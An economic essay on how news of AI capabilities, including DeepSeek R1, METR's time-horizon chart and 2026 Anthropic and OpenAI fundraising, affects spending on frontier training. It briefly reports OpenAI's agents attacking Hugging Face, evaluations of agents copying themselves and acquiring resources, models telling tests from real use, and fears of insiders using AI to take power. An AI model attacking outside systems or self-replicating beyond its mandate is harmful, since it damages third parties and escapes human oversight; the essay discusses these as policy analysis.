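| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from four US laboratories | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Over 18 months, use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew 39-fold, while use of all other models grew more than 200-fold.

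The growth in use of other models fits the Jevons paradox, because most of them were cheap. The paradox explains the growth in closed models less convincingly, because their prices had not clearly fallen. In January 2025, a million output tokens cost $10 from GPT-4o and $15 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In July 2026, a million cost $30 from GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 from Claude Fable 5. Customers were buying far more of a better product at similar or higher prices, though the laboratories also sold cheaper models, which the table doesn't list separately.

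Cheap models also gained share much later than they should have if R1's low price had been the main cause. In the first year after R1's release, total use grew 14-fold, but the four laboratories kept nearly the same share.

AI agents are probably a large part of the explanation. An agent works through a task in many steps and uses far more tokens than a chatbot. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that requests in which a model used an outside tool rose from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026. Agents became popular because models got better at long tasks, but lower prices also made them affordable. OpenRouter is also a small and unusual sample, since Borri and colleagues estimate that it handles about 2% of the world's tokens and think developers are overrepresented.

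Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by 69% in the year to April 2025, from $26 billion, and by 86% in the following year. The faster growth is consistent with the Jevons paradox, but it could also be due to better models or to orders that customers had placed before R1. The fear behind the sell-off didn't come true, at least over 18 months, but the evidence doesn't show that R1 increased spending.

### Would cheaper training raise training budgets?

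More use of AI increases demand for chips to serve customers. Training budgets could still fall if laboratories can get the same results for less. In the earlier budget model, a company maximised 2θ√x − x, where θ was its optimism, so its best budget was θ². Suppose better algorithms make each dollar do k times as much work. The company then maximises

2θ√(kx) − x

and the best budget is kθ². If efficiency doubles, a company that would have spent $10 billion spends $20 billion.

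This result depends on how quickly the returns to a better model diminish. If the benefits grow with the logarithm of effective computing, the company maximises θ × ln(kx) − x. Its best budget is θ for any k, so it spends $10 billion both before and after the improvement. If it only wants a model that reaches a fixed standard, its spending falls to $5 billion.

On 27 January 2025, investors seem to have feared something like the last case. But companies at the frontier are trying to stay ahead of each other, so a fixed standard doesn't describe their goal well. It fits much better for companies that need a model for a routine task, and these companies can now download one instead of paying for training.

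R1 also led American companies to train different kinds of models. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia released open-weight models in the following year or so. Taboga compares this to established software companies adopting free software in the 1990s and 2000s. The open-weight models were smaller than the companies' best models, so they added little to frontier training.

The response to K3 was faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days, and it overtook K3 on the leaderboard that Taboga uses. Anthropic must have trained most or all of it before K3 appeared, so K3 may have affected the release date but can't have caused the investment. Some commentators think American laboratories hold finished models in reserve for such moments, though no public evidence confirms this.

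### Studies of many companies and many releases

A single episode can always have another explanation. Averaging over many releases should help, because unrelated news ought to cancel out.

A 2023 study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, which Borri and colleagues describe, used AI to judge which tasks language models could do and estimated how exposed each company's workforce was. After ChatGPT's release, shares in highly exposed companies gained about 5% relative to those with low exposure, and the effect was stronger for companies with valuable data. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the same day that a speech by the Federal Reserve chair about slower interest rate rises lifted the S&P 500 by about 3%. Comparing the two groups of companies fully removes the effect of the speech only if both groups are equally sensitive to interest rates.

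Borri and colleagues instead used share prices to measure companies' exposure to AI consumption. They combined weekly growth in OpenRouter's tokens, revenue and users into one index, then estimated how strongly each company's shares had moved with it over the previous 13 weeks. They compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth in the periods surrounding 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 releases by other developers.

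From the day of a frontier release to five trading days later, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjusting for other characteristics that predict returns, such as size and recent performance, the gap was 0.9% and significant only at the 10% level. Share prices reacted less to the other developers' releases. The gap began to open before the frontier releases, perhaps because of leaks or early access, or because laboratories release models when interest in AI is already rising. There were 65 releases in little more than two years, so many of the measurement windows must overlap.

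The study is better evidence about which companies benefit from AI than about which companies pay for it. Retail was the most exposed industry, technology companies had an average exposure close to zero, and the most exposed company in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which sells advertising software. A model release that raises the share prices of the most exposed companies gives them no obvious reason to fund a training run.

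News about AI agents can also reduce the value of other companies. In early 2026 Anthropic promoted Claude Code as a way to modernise COBOL, an old programming language that banks and insurers still rely on. Gong studied 31 companies: eight that earn money from maintaining or replacing old software, 16 financial companies that use it, and seven software and cloud companies as a benchmark. From the day before to the day after 24 February 2026, the eight vendors fell by 6.4% relative to the benchmark, with a standard error of 1.4 points, and the financial companies fell by 2.6%.

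The result depends heavily on including 23 February, when CNBC covered the story and investors evidently reacted. If the window starts on 24 February, the vendors' loss is only 0.9% and the financial companies gain slightly. The standard errors are probably also too small, because the companies in each group were responding to the same news and so aren't independent observations. In a regression that also included how often each company's filings mentioned old software, those mentions predicted very little, and being a vendor was associated with a 2.6-point loss, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

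If Gong is right, investors expected Anthropic's product to take business from companies like IBM. That raises V for whoever owns the best agents, so it's a reason to invest in frontier training. But Anthropic's shares weren't listed at the time, and the study covered only companies that stood to lose business.

### Bond yields

If investors think AI will transform the economy, the effects should reach assets unrelated to technology. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for these effects in the yields on US government bonds, which are the returns investors get for lending to the government.

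Standard theory predicts that government bond yields rise when people expect either great wealth or disaster. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, as do people who doubt they will be alive. If they save less, the government has to offer a higher return to borrow from them.

The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields fell on average by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

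To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often yields moved as much. For 10-year bonds and a window of 15 trading days on each side, this happened less than 1% of the time. They also shifted the whole series of yields forwards and backwards against the release dates, which gave a probability of 4%. After correcting for testing many kinds of bond, the probabilities were about 4% and 8%. With windows of 30 days on each side they were 13% and 15%, so the evidence is only suggestive.

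Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting website Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier at the time of 17 of the releases and later at the time of 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases with good news. This makes it more likely that the releases contributed to the fall, because a coincidental fall wouldn't be expected to match the forecasts.

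Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added more open-weight models and found that their releases had the opposite effect. He compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones:

| Releases | Change in 30-year yield after 15 trading days | Probability of a result this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | down 13–18 basis points | 1% or less |
| Open | up 11–15 basis points | 4–8% |
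| Difference | 27–30 basis points | less than 1% |

When he pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. The results for corporate bonds of more than three years were similar, so the pattern isn't limited to government debt. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no clear difference between releases that brought forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. Andrews and Farboodi report that adding Meta and DeepSeek to their sample changes their results little.

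The estimated effect is large enough that it should be visible without statistics, which is a reason to doubt it. Björkegren calculated that the original estimates implied that AI releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%. Yields were higher at the end of 2025 than when ChatGPT appeared, so something else would have had to raise them by more than that.

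Even if the effect is real, economists disagree about what it means. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd response to good news about AI. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a more optimistic explanation. When the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower return. By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. Saving might also rise because AI makes wealthy households wealthier, and they save a large share of their income.

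None of these explanations is specific to frontier training, but lower yields could make it slightly cheaper to finance. A company that borrows $10 billion at a rate 10 basis points lower saves $10 million a year. In the threshold rule, if a training run pays off after five years, cutting the discount rate from 10% to 9.9% raises the payoff's present value by less than 0.5%, which would lower the threshold in the original example from 10% to about 9.95%.

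### From a share price to a training budget

Nvidia's market value fell by $600 billion because investors lowered their estimate of its future profits. No money left the company, and no laboratory lost funding. A change in share price affects frontier training only if it changes what someone with a training budget can afford or wants to do.

Share prices affect investment in training most directly through the sale of new shares. A company whose share price has dropped by 35%, as Zhipu's did after K3, has to sell 54% more shares to raise the same amount. Its existing owners give up a larger part of the company, so they may prefer a smaller training run. A higher valuation has the opposite effect. In the days after K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. It could use the money for more computers, since it had just stopped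 accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough to serve them.

This mattered much less for the companies that paid for most frontier training in 2025. The large technology companies relied mainly on profits and borrowing, and OpenAI and Anthropic sold their shares privately. For K3, Taboga could find prices for the two laboratories only in futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. These futures fell 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic, but so few people trade them that the prices may mean little.

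Lenders can also respond to share prices. When a borrower's market value falls, there is less equity to absorb losses before lenders lose money, so they may charge more interest or refuse to lend. This risk is greater for companies that borrow heavily to build data centres, such as Oracle, than for Alphabet.

Shareholders can also pressure managers. In October 2022 an investor in Meta, Altimeter Capital, published a letter asking it to cut annual capital expenditure by at least $5 billion. Two days later, Meta forecast an increase, and its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. Meta lowered the top of the forecast within two weeks, and investors' anger probably contributed to the larger cut in February 2023, along with the cheaper data centre design. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so he could have refused. Managers whom shareholders can remove would presumably give in sooner.

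Finally, managers may learn from share prices, which combine the opinions of thousands of investors who each know something about customers, competitors or costs. A manager who is unsure whether AI will be profitable might take a sharp fall as a warning. But the managers of a frontier laboratory know much more than outside investors about what their next model can do, so they have good reason to ignore the market on that question. They might learn more from it about demand, or about how much investors will pay for new shares.

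In the R1 episode, most of these pressures were weak. Chip makers suffered the biggest losses, while the companies with the largest training and data centre budgets lost little or gained. Their managers therefore had no strong reason to cut spending, even before the next day's rally. A similar shock would affect frontier training more if it lowered the share price of a laboratory that was about to sell more shares. This became possible for a leading American laboratory when Anthropic listed in November 2026, although Anthropic has enough cash to wait for a better price.

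## The dispute over publishing capability evaluations

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or working for hours without supervision, and have to decide what to publish. Customers will pay for many of the same abilities, so a report meant to warn governments may also encourage investors, as Cotra feared in 2023.

The best-documented argument about publishing capability evaluations concerns ARC Evals, a group that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano started within the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The group later became an independent organisation called METR.

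### What ARC Evals withheld in 2023

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested whether agents built from language models and tools such as a web browser could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. ARC Evals described this first public report as a pilot study for the tests that safe development would need.

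ARC Evals published how many agents completed each task but left out full transcripts and detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly, for reasons given in its *Managing risks of our own work*. Its best guess was that publishing everything would have reduced risk and that most stakeholders would have approved. But some reviewers of the draft had serious concerns and there had been little public debate, so it chose caution. It invited safety researchers to ask for more and said it would share some of the material with laboratories and policymakers.

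The reviewers had some reason to worry. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, told ARC Evals that he had been inspired by the description of its earlier tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-4's risks. Auto-GPT gave a language model a goal and let it choose its own steps, much as the evaluators' agents did.

So at least one person, Richards, built something because of a published safety evaluation. But he used a model that OpenAI had already trained, and someone else would probably have written a similar program soon. LangChain, a toolkit for building such agents, predated the published tests and was developed independently of them.

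### Christiano's case for publishing more

At the evaluators' request, Christiano wrote an essay arguing that they should eventually publish much more. He accepted that information about capabilities can speed up AI, because people who underestimate models may invest more once they learn what the models can do, and better evaluations may help researchers make progress.

Christiano thought these effects were small, mainly because the people who push AI forward work with language models every day and already have a good sense of what they can do. The most eager developers were also pushing so hard in 2023 that they were short of chips and trained researchers, so each new enthusiast would add less than the one before. And researchers often find the same ideas independently. He said that within two months of GPT-3's release, several people discovered that the model did better when it wrote out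 its reasoning.

Policymakers and other outsiders have much more to learn, and he expected them to act mainly in response to dangerous capabilities. Laboratories would benefit too, because a company that underestimates its own model may spend too little on security or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use.

Christiano guessed that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. He called this a "wild guess" and gave no calculation. The ratio leaves some room for error. At the low end of his range, if the benefits are half as large as he thought and the harm is twice as large, the ratio is still 1.25. If the benefits are a third as large and the harm is twice as large, it drops to 0.83 and publishing does more harm than good.

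The ratio compares effects on safety, not amounts of money. Someone could accept it and still expect publication to increase spending on frontier training.

### A day now for half a day later

Christiano also argued that slower progress later would partly offset some acceleration. If investors fund the easy improvements today, nobody can make them later, when more money arrives. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it down by half a day later. He also guessed that a later day was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would be more attentive.

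Suppose a useful agent would have arrived on day 100 and a dangerous one on day 200. Extra investment brings the useful agent forward to day 99, but half of that one-day gain is later lost, so the dangerous agent arrives on day 199.5. Society then has one day less to prepare before the useful agent arrives and half a day more between the two agents. If a day of preparation after the useful agent arrives is worth twice as much as a day before, the loss and the gain cancel out.

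More generally, if the slowdown returns c days and each is worth v of today's days, then

net gain = c × v − 1

Christiano was sympathetic to values of c anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and thought v could be well above 2:

| Days returned (c) | Net gain if v = 1 | If v = 2 | If v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

If none of the lost time is regained later, each day of acceleration loses a full day, however valuable later days are. If 0.9 days are regained, acceleration is worthwhile once a later day is worth 11% more than a day now. The argument therefore depends heavily on c, the share of lost time regained later, which nobody has measured.

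The half-day was also an estimate for cheap improvements to agent software. Christiano pointed out that speeding up every part of AI by a day must bring everything forward by a day, so the average value of c is zero. He put software above that average and more or better computing well below it. If c were −0.5 for chips, extra investment in them would lose the equivalent of two days at v = 2. Most of the money for frontier training is spent on computing, so his favourable estimate for agent software should not be used for frontier training.

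He did think that buying existing chips sooner could slow AI progress later. If laboratories buy every available chip this year, they can train bigger models next year, but the next increase in size has to wait until manufacturers make more chips, and the one after that until they build new factories. Even so, he thought faster investment in general was harmful, though much less so than people feared.

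### Does early investment use up later gains?

If news about AI capabilities only changes the date of a single purchase, early investment uses up later gains, because a company can't spend the same money twice. But if the news brings forward the company's whole spending plan, each later training run also happens sooner, and there is no slowdown until the company reaches some limit.

Christiano illustrated his view by imagining that GPT-4 had been trained in 2012 for $250 million. Developers would have needed a huge number of that era's slower computers, and he thought humanity would have been safer because the next steps would have been so expensive. The example assumes that the spending would not have led chip makers to develop better chips sooner.

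Critics of this view think that AI progress speeds up later progress. Revenue from a better model pays for the next one. Success attracts students, founders and lenders, and chip makers build factories to meet the demand. The effect could become much stronger if AI systems begin to do a large part of AI research. Christiano replied that both theory and the previous ten years of AI counted against this objection, but he didn't set out the analysis.

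Progress since then gives the critics some support. In *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, METR researcher Joel Becker said that AI companies' spending on computing for research had grown about as fast as the length of the tasks their models could complete. METR had first estimated that this length doubled every six or seven months, but Becker had come to think that about four months fitted recent models better. He didn't expect a slowdown for at least a few years, partly because companies had already planned their data centres for 2027 and 2028.

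Three years after the investment boom of 2023, there was no visible sign that it had used up later gains. Progress might have been even faster without the boom, because developers would have had more easy improvements left to make. But Christiano's half-day estimate looks optimistic for frontier training, at least over a few years.

### Investors are outsiders too

Christiano's argument that outsiders learn the most also applies to investors, since most pension funds and sovereign wealth funds don't work with language models every day. In the earlier threshold example, good evidence could change only the decision of the outsider who gave a run a 5% chance of success. A report that alerts a minister could also reassure a fund manager, who may be able to act much sooner.

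Visible progress helps laboratories raise very large sums because a laboratory that needs tens of billions of dollars has to persuade people who can't judge its research. These people may trust an independent non-profit's evaluations more than the company's own benchmark scores. Christiano answered that information affects policy more than investment, since governments need clarity and consensus to act, while plenty of investors were already excited. This argument was more plausible in 2023 than after Anthropic's listing, which let many more outsiders invest in a frontier laboratory.

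Evaluations can also show researchers what to work on. One reader of the 2023 report feared that laboratories would compete for the best score on its tests, and suggested publishing only the highest result on each task, without naming the model. The evaluators replied that their count of successful agents already made models hard to compare. METR's later charts name every model. Becker suspects that METR's tasks increasingly resemble the tasks companies train on, though this may be because both need tasks a computer can mark quickly.

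Christiano was especially relaxed about speeding up the development of agents. He expected them to work through steps that people could read and check, which would make them safer than a single larger model. Critics expected laboratories to train agents on whole tasks by rewarding good results, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. Both methods turned out to be important. The venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in *2026: This is AGI* (2026) that training by reward and better software around the model were each working well. Agents have also become a major reason to buy access to frontier models, so information about them now bears directly on what the next model could earn.

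Both sides of this dispute mostly assume that investors underestimate AI. If investors are instead too optimistic, an accurate evaluation should reduce spending. Becker said that benchmarks make models look more useful than they are in practice, where tasks are messier and involve other people. Laboratories have little reason to advertise this, so if independent evaluators published nothing, investors would have only the companies' own claims.

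### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that announcing major advances would make rivals race harder. He now believes, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, that rivals will race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expects the Chinese government to learn of American advances even if the American public doesn't, and notes that the Soviet Union learned Manhattan Project secrets that were kept from Congress.

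He mainly worries that a few dozen people could decide in secret whether an extremely powerful system is safe, and could use it to take power. He wants companies whose models exceed certain scores to publish their best internal results, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and explain publicly why they think these models are safe.

News of a competitor's success could increase a laboratory's spending even if the laboratory is already racing as hard as it can. Suppose it can raise $20 billion and spends all of it. If the news persuades investors to offer $30 billion, the laboratory spends 50% more. News could also increase spending at a company such as Alphabet, which isn't yet racing as hard as it can because it could borrow more than it does. Kokotajlo's claim about rivals holds best when chips or electricity are the limit, because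 more money then can't buy much more training in the short run.

Critics of his proposals also doubted that American companies spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. They thought his measures would show competitors which research directions were promising and help them justify very large investments. Competitors could also train their own models on the outputs.

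A defender of the proposals replied that investors and people in the industry already basically know what is happening, while the public can dismiss it as hype unless a credible source confirms it. One critic added that forced sharing might reduce investment, since a company gains less from research that its competitors can copy, but was unsure how far to trust this reasoning.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

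Anthropic could have released Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, but didn't. Its defenders say it gave up publicity and probably investment to avoid starting a race. Critics reply that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI anyway. One critic, who offered no supporting documents, estimated a roughly 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

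OpenAI didn't need Claude to discover that capable language models were possible. It showed Bill Gates a stronger model in September 2022. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the safety group Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI had finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing the model in March 2023. A demonstration of Claude could have hurried ChatGPT's release by warning OpenAI that a competitor was nearly ready to launch, but it can't have caused GPT-4's training run, which was already over.

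Anthropic held off on releasing Claude, but OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed the public what chatbots could do. One company can delay public information only until another releases a similar product. If the story of the leak is true, the secrecy also failed badly, because a competitor learned about Claude while most policymakers did not.

An evaluator has even less control over what people learn about a model. If METR keeps its results secret, the developer can still release the model, and customers can find out for themselves what it can do.

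### METR's chart and the people who use it

METR became more open over time. In 2024, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o on 77 tasks in 30 groups and published additional details of the method. Its best-known work since then is a chart of time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete.

METR first times people with relevant skills on each task. It usually hires about three per task and pays bonuses for speed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, twice that of the previous leader.

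The figure describes how long people need for the task, not how long the model works on it. Joe Weisenthal, a host of Odd Lots, admitted that he first took it to mean the model's working time. At an 80% success rate, the horizon is about a fifth as long, which would be about two and a half hours for the same model.

A business might want to know what a model can do 99% of the time, but METR (2026) explained that measuring this would take about 300 very varied tasks for each range of task lengths. If even 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero. Extrapolating to tasks that take months or years is even riskier, because people usually work together on projects that long and METR's tasks have no collaborators.

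A Sequoia essay cited METR's measurements and called the performance of long-horizon agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". Assuming a doubling every seven months, Sequoia expected agents to complete a day's work reliably by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. It estimated that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes in early 2026. Reaching an eight-hour day from there takes four doublings, which is 28 months at Sequoia's rate but 16 months, a year less, at the four-month rate that Becker favoured.

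The essay shows that a large investor publicly used METR's work to explain its optimism, but not that the chart changed any investment. Sequoia wrote it mainly for founders of companies that build products on existing models. Sequoia also thanked staff of OpenAI and Anthropic for reviewing drafts, so it had other ways of learning about agents.

The hosts of Odd Lots said that people were basing a lot of investment decisions on METR's charts. They gave no example of a fund that had done so, though one of them had seen a Reddit user respond to a chart by asking how to invest in OpenAI. Chris Painter, METR's president, told them that investment firms contacted METR only occasionally. Investors can use a public chart without contacting METR, so this doesn't rule out a larger influence.

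METR deals most with the laboratories, because it needs access to their models. Painter thought companies spent more time assessing frontier capabilities than the government did. If so, policymakers may so far have benefited less from publication than Christiano hoped.

Painter still wants investors to be well informed. If AI is about to automate AI research, he would prefer Wall Street to know, since humanity can't decide what to do about something it doesn't expect. He worries more about debt, because a company that borrows heavily to build data centres may have to keep expanding even if it later finds that its systems are dangerous. Anthropic's contracts make this a practical concern. A laboratory might sign such commitments partly because of an encouraging chart, and it would still be bound by them if a later chart were frightening.

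### How far ahead are insiders?

Publication can bring an outsider's decision forward by at most the time between insiders learning something and outsiders learning it. Buck guessed that working at a leading laboratory was as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the laboratory staff he asked gave similar answers. Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists.

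The last column below shows how much the cost of a frontier run would grow during each delay, at the historical rate of 2.4-fold a year:

| Case or estimate | Insiders' lead | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 1 month | 8% |
| Buck's overall estimate | 2.5 months | 20% |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | 3–9 months | 24–93% |
| GPT-4 | about 7 months | 67% |
| o1 | 10 months | 107% |

The entries for individual models are also Buck's estimates. For Mythos, he counted from when Anthropic began using the model internally to when it published test results, because the company had not released the model. For o1, he counted from the first reports of OpenAI's method in November 2023.

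If every funder waited for public information, and laboratories published everything immediately, spending at a given date could be higher by roughly the percentage in the last column. The real effect should be much smaller, because many funders already have private information. If only a third of the money came from funders who relied on public information, closing a gap of 2.5 months would add about 7%.

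Buck's estimate is for a researcher with many friends at AI companies, and it covers everything relevant to safety, including how companies train and supervise their models. An ordinary fund manager is probably further behind, though an investor who attends a company's private briefings may be less far behind, at least on that company. Insiders also make mistakes. Buck recalls that ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and that DeepSeek's V3 was better than most staff at American laboratories had expected.

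Competition has probably shortened the lead that laboratories' internal models have over public ones, since a laboratory that waits seven months to release a model now risks losing its customers. The lead could grow again if one company used its own AI to get far ahead and no longer needed to release its best models. But secrecy would make it harder to raise money, because investors usually want to see users and revenue. The company would have to sell weaker models, show its results privately to a few rich funders or turn to a government.

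### Telling only governments and evaluators

Evaluators could try to inform policymakers without encouraging investors by sharing results privately. ARC Evals shared some results this way in 2023, but it also planned to give unpublished material to laboratories, which are best able to use it to train better models. Sharing it with laboratories is safe only if Christiano was right that they have little to learn from it.

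Sixteen companies accepted a more formal version of selective disclosure at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to be open about how they manage risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share more detailed information with their governments or other trusted bodies. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists information the companies could disclose before a frontier run begins, including the run's dates, the amount of computation, the expected capabilities, the location of the computers and the plans for testing.

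Belfield would share security details only with trusted bodies such as governments, because those details could help attackers. He left open whether companies should publish expected capabilities and computation. This information would help schools, employers and officials prepare, but competitors could use it to estimate costs and release dates and change their own plans.

If a developer publishes how much computation it plans to use for a training run, competitors can estimate its budget by multiplying that amount by the price of computing. They could then respond months before there is a model to evaluate. Disclosure before training may therefore affect investment more than later test results do, which strengthens the case for telling only governments at that stage. Some of the information would become public anyway. Belfield points out that a one-gigawatt computing site is hard to hide,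 and that a company is unlikely to build one for anything except frontier training.

Private disclosure also has drawbacks. Outside scientists can't check the evidence for mistakes, and officials may find it difficult to justify strict rules if they can't show it to voters. Laboratories could still share good news with chosen investors, so investors without that access would fall further behind. A confidential warning could also lead governments to spend more on AI if they want to fund it themselves.

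California already requires limited private disclosure. Under a state law, SB 53, companies report to the state's emergency services office every three months on the risks of models they use internally, according to Buck. If insiders are typically only 2.5 months ahead of well-informed outsiders, some of what officials read in these reports could already be public.

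## Fundraising by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced $217 billion of private investment between February and May 2026, much of it from funds and companies that could ask to see results before they were public. In the following months, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, and Anthropic listed its shares on a stock exchange. So there was both good and bad news in 2026, and investors in private and public markets could respond to it.

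In the table, run-rate revenue means recent revenue scaled up to a full year, typically the latest month's multiplied by 12.

| Date (2026) | Capability or safety news | Money and revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 a week earlier | Anthropic raises $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation; run-rate revenue $14 billion |
| 31 March | OpenAI had recently launched GPT-5.4 | OpenAI closes a $122 billion round at $852 billion; revenue $2 billion a month |
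| Early April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's run-rate revenue reaches $30 billion |
| 15 April | | Press reports offers to Anthropic at about $800 billion |
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 at about this time | Anthropic raises $65 billion at $965 billion; run-rate revenue above $47 billion |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | |
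| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI is shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | | Press reports that OpenAI wants at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion |
| 6 November | | OpenAI has received about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion |
| 18 November | Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 nine days earlier | Anthropic prices its shares at $83; run-rate revenue was $81 billion at the end of October |

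### Did capability or revenue set the price?

A company's valuation can be split into two parts:

valuation = run-rate revenue × price per dollar of revenue

A model that immediately attracts customers raises the first part, while one that only makes investors more hopeful about later years raises the second.

| Deal | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Price per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $380 billion | $14 billion | $27 |
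| Offers to Anthropic, April | about $800 billion | $30 billion | $27 |
| Anthropic, May | $965 billion | $47 billion | $21 |
| Anthropic's listing, November | about $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | $19 |
| OpenAI, March | $852 billion | $24 billion | $36 |
| OpenAI, November | $1.25 trillion | about $70 billion | $18 |

Anthropic's valuation grew 2.5-fold between February and May, while its revenue grew 3.4-fold. At February's ratio of valuation to revenue, the company would have been worth about $1.3 trillion in May. Revenue growth is therefore more than enough to explain the higher valuation.

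Mythos Preview makes this a better test than usual because it was strong evidence of capability but had produced little revenue. METR put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, the highest it had measured, but Anthropic offered the model only in a limited preview, so most customers couldn't buy it. If Mythos had made investors much more optimistic, they should have offered more per dollar of revenue in April than in February, but they offered about the same.

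Mythos may still have had an effect. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows, because rapid growth gets harder to sustain, so the April offers might have been lower without Mythos. By the end of May, Anthropic was also promising a wide release of Mythos within weeks, which gave investors reason to expect revenue from it.

The timing of the talks doesn't settle whether public information about capabilities affected the investment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported on 15 April that Anthropic had so far resisted several offers. These had arrived around the time of both the Mythos announcement and the $30 billion revenue figure, which The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* (2026) cited together. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation*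 (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering offers at valuations above $900 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) reported that it was still in early talks on 12 May, and Anthropic announced the round on 28 May. None of these reports shows when an investor first decided to make an offer.

Journalists at the time gave more credit to customers. Fortune (2026) listed Mythos as one source of Anthropic's momentum, along with new consumers, businesses' adoption of its programming agent Claude Code, and strong business sales. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers.

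### What the investors said

The two funding announcements quote six investors. All six refer to business use or commercial success, and three also praise technical progress. In February, Choo Yong Cheen of GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, called Anthropic "the clear category leader in enterprise AI" and mentioned its "breakthrough capabilities", according to Anthropic (2026). Philippe Laffont of the investment firm Coatue pointed to its focus on programming agents and its progress towards large-scale adoption.

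In May, Marc Stad of Dragoneer called the technological progress "breathtaking". But neither Anthropic (2026) nor anyone quoted in its announcement mentioned Mythos.

These statements are weak evidence of motive, because Anthropic published them after investors had already agreed to pay. The lists of investors are more useful. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the May round, and all four had bought shares in February. As shareholders, they had probably followed the company closely and learned less from public news than a new investor would have. A high price would also raise the value of the shares they already held.

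Many investors backed both laboratories. Of the 28 investors that OpenAI (2026) named in March, 19 also appear in at least one of Anthropic's two announcements. Coatue co-led both of Anthropic's rounds, joined OpenAI's in March and reportedly led OpenAI's next one. An investor like this would have reason to invest more in total if it learned that AI in general is more useful than it had thought, but news that one laboratory has overtaken the other is mainly a reason to divide its money differently.

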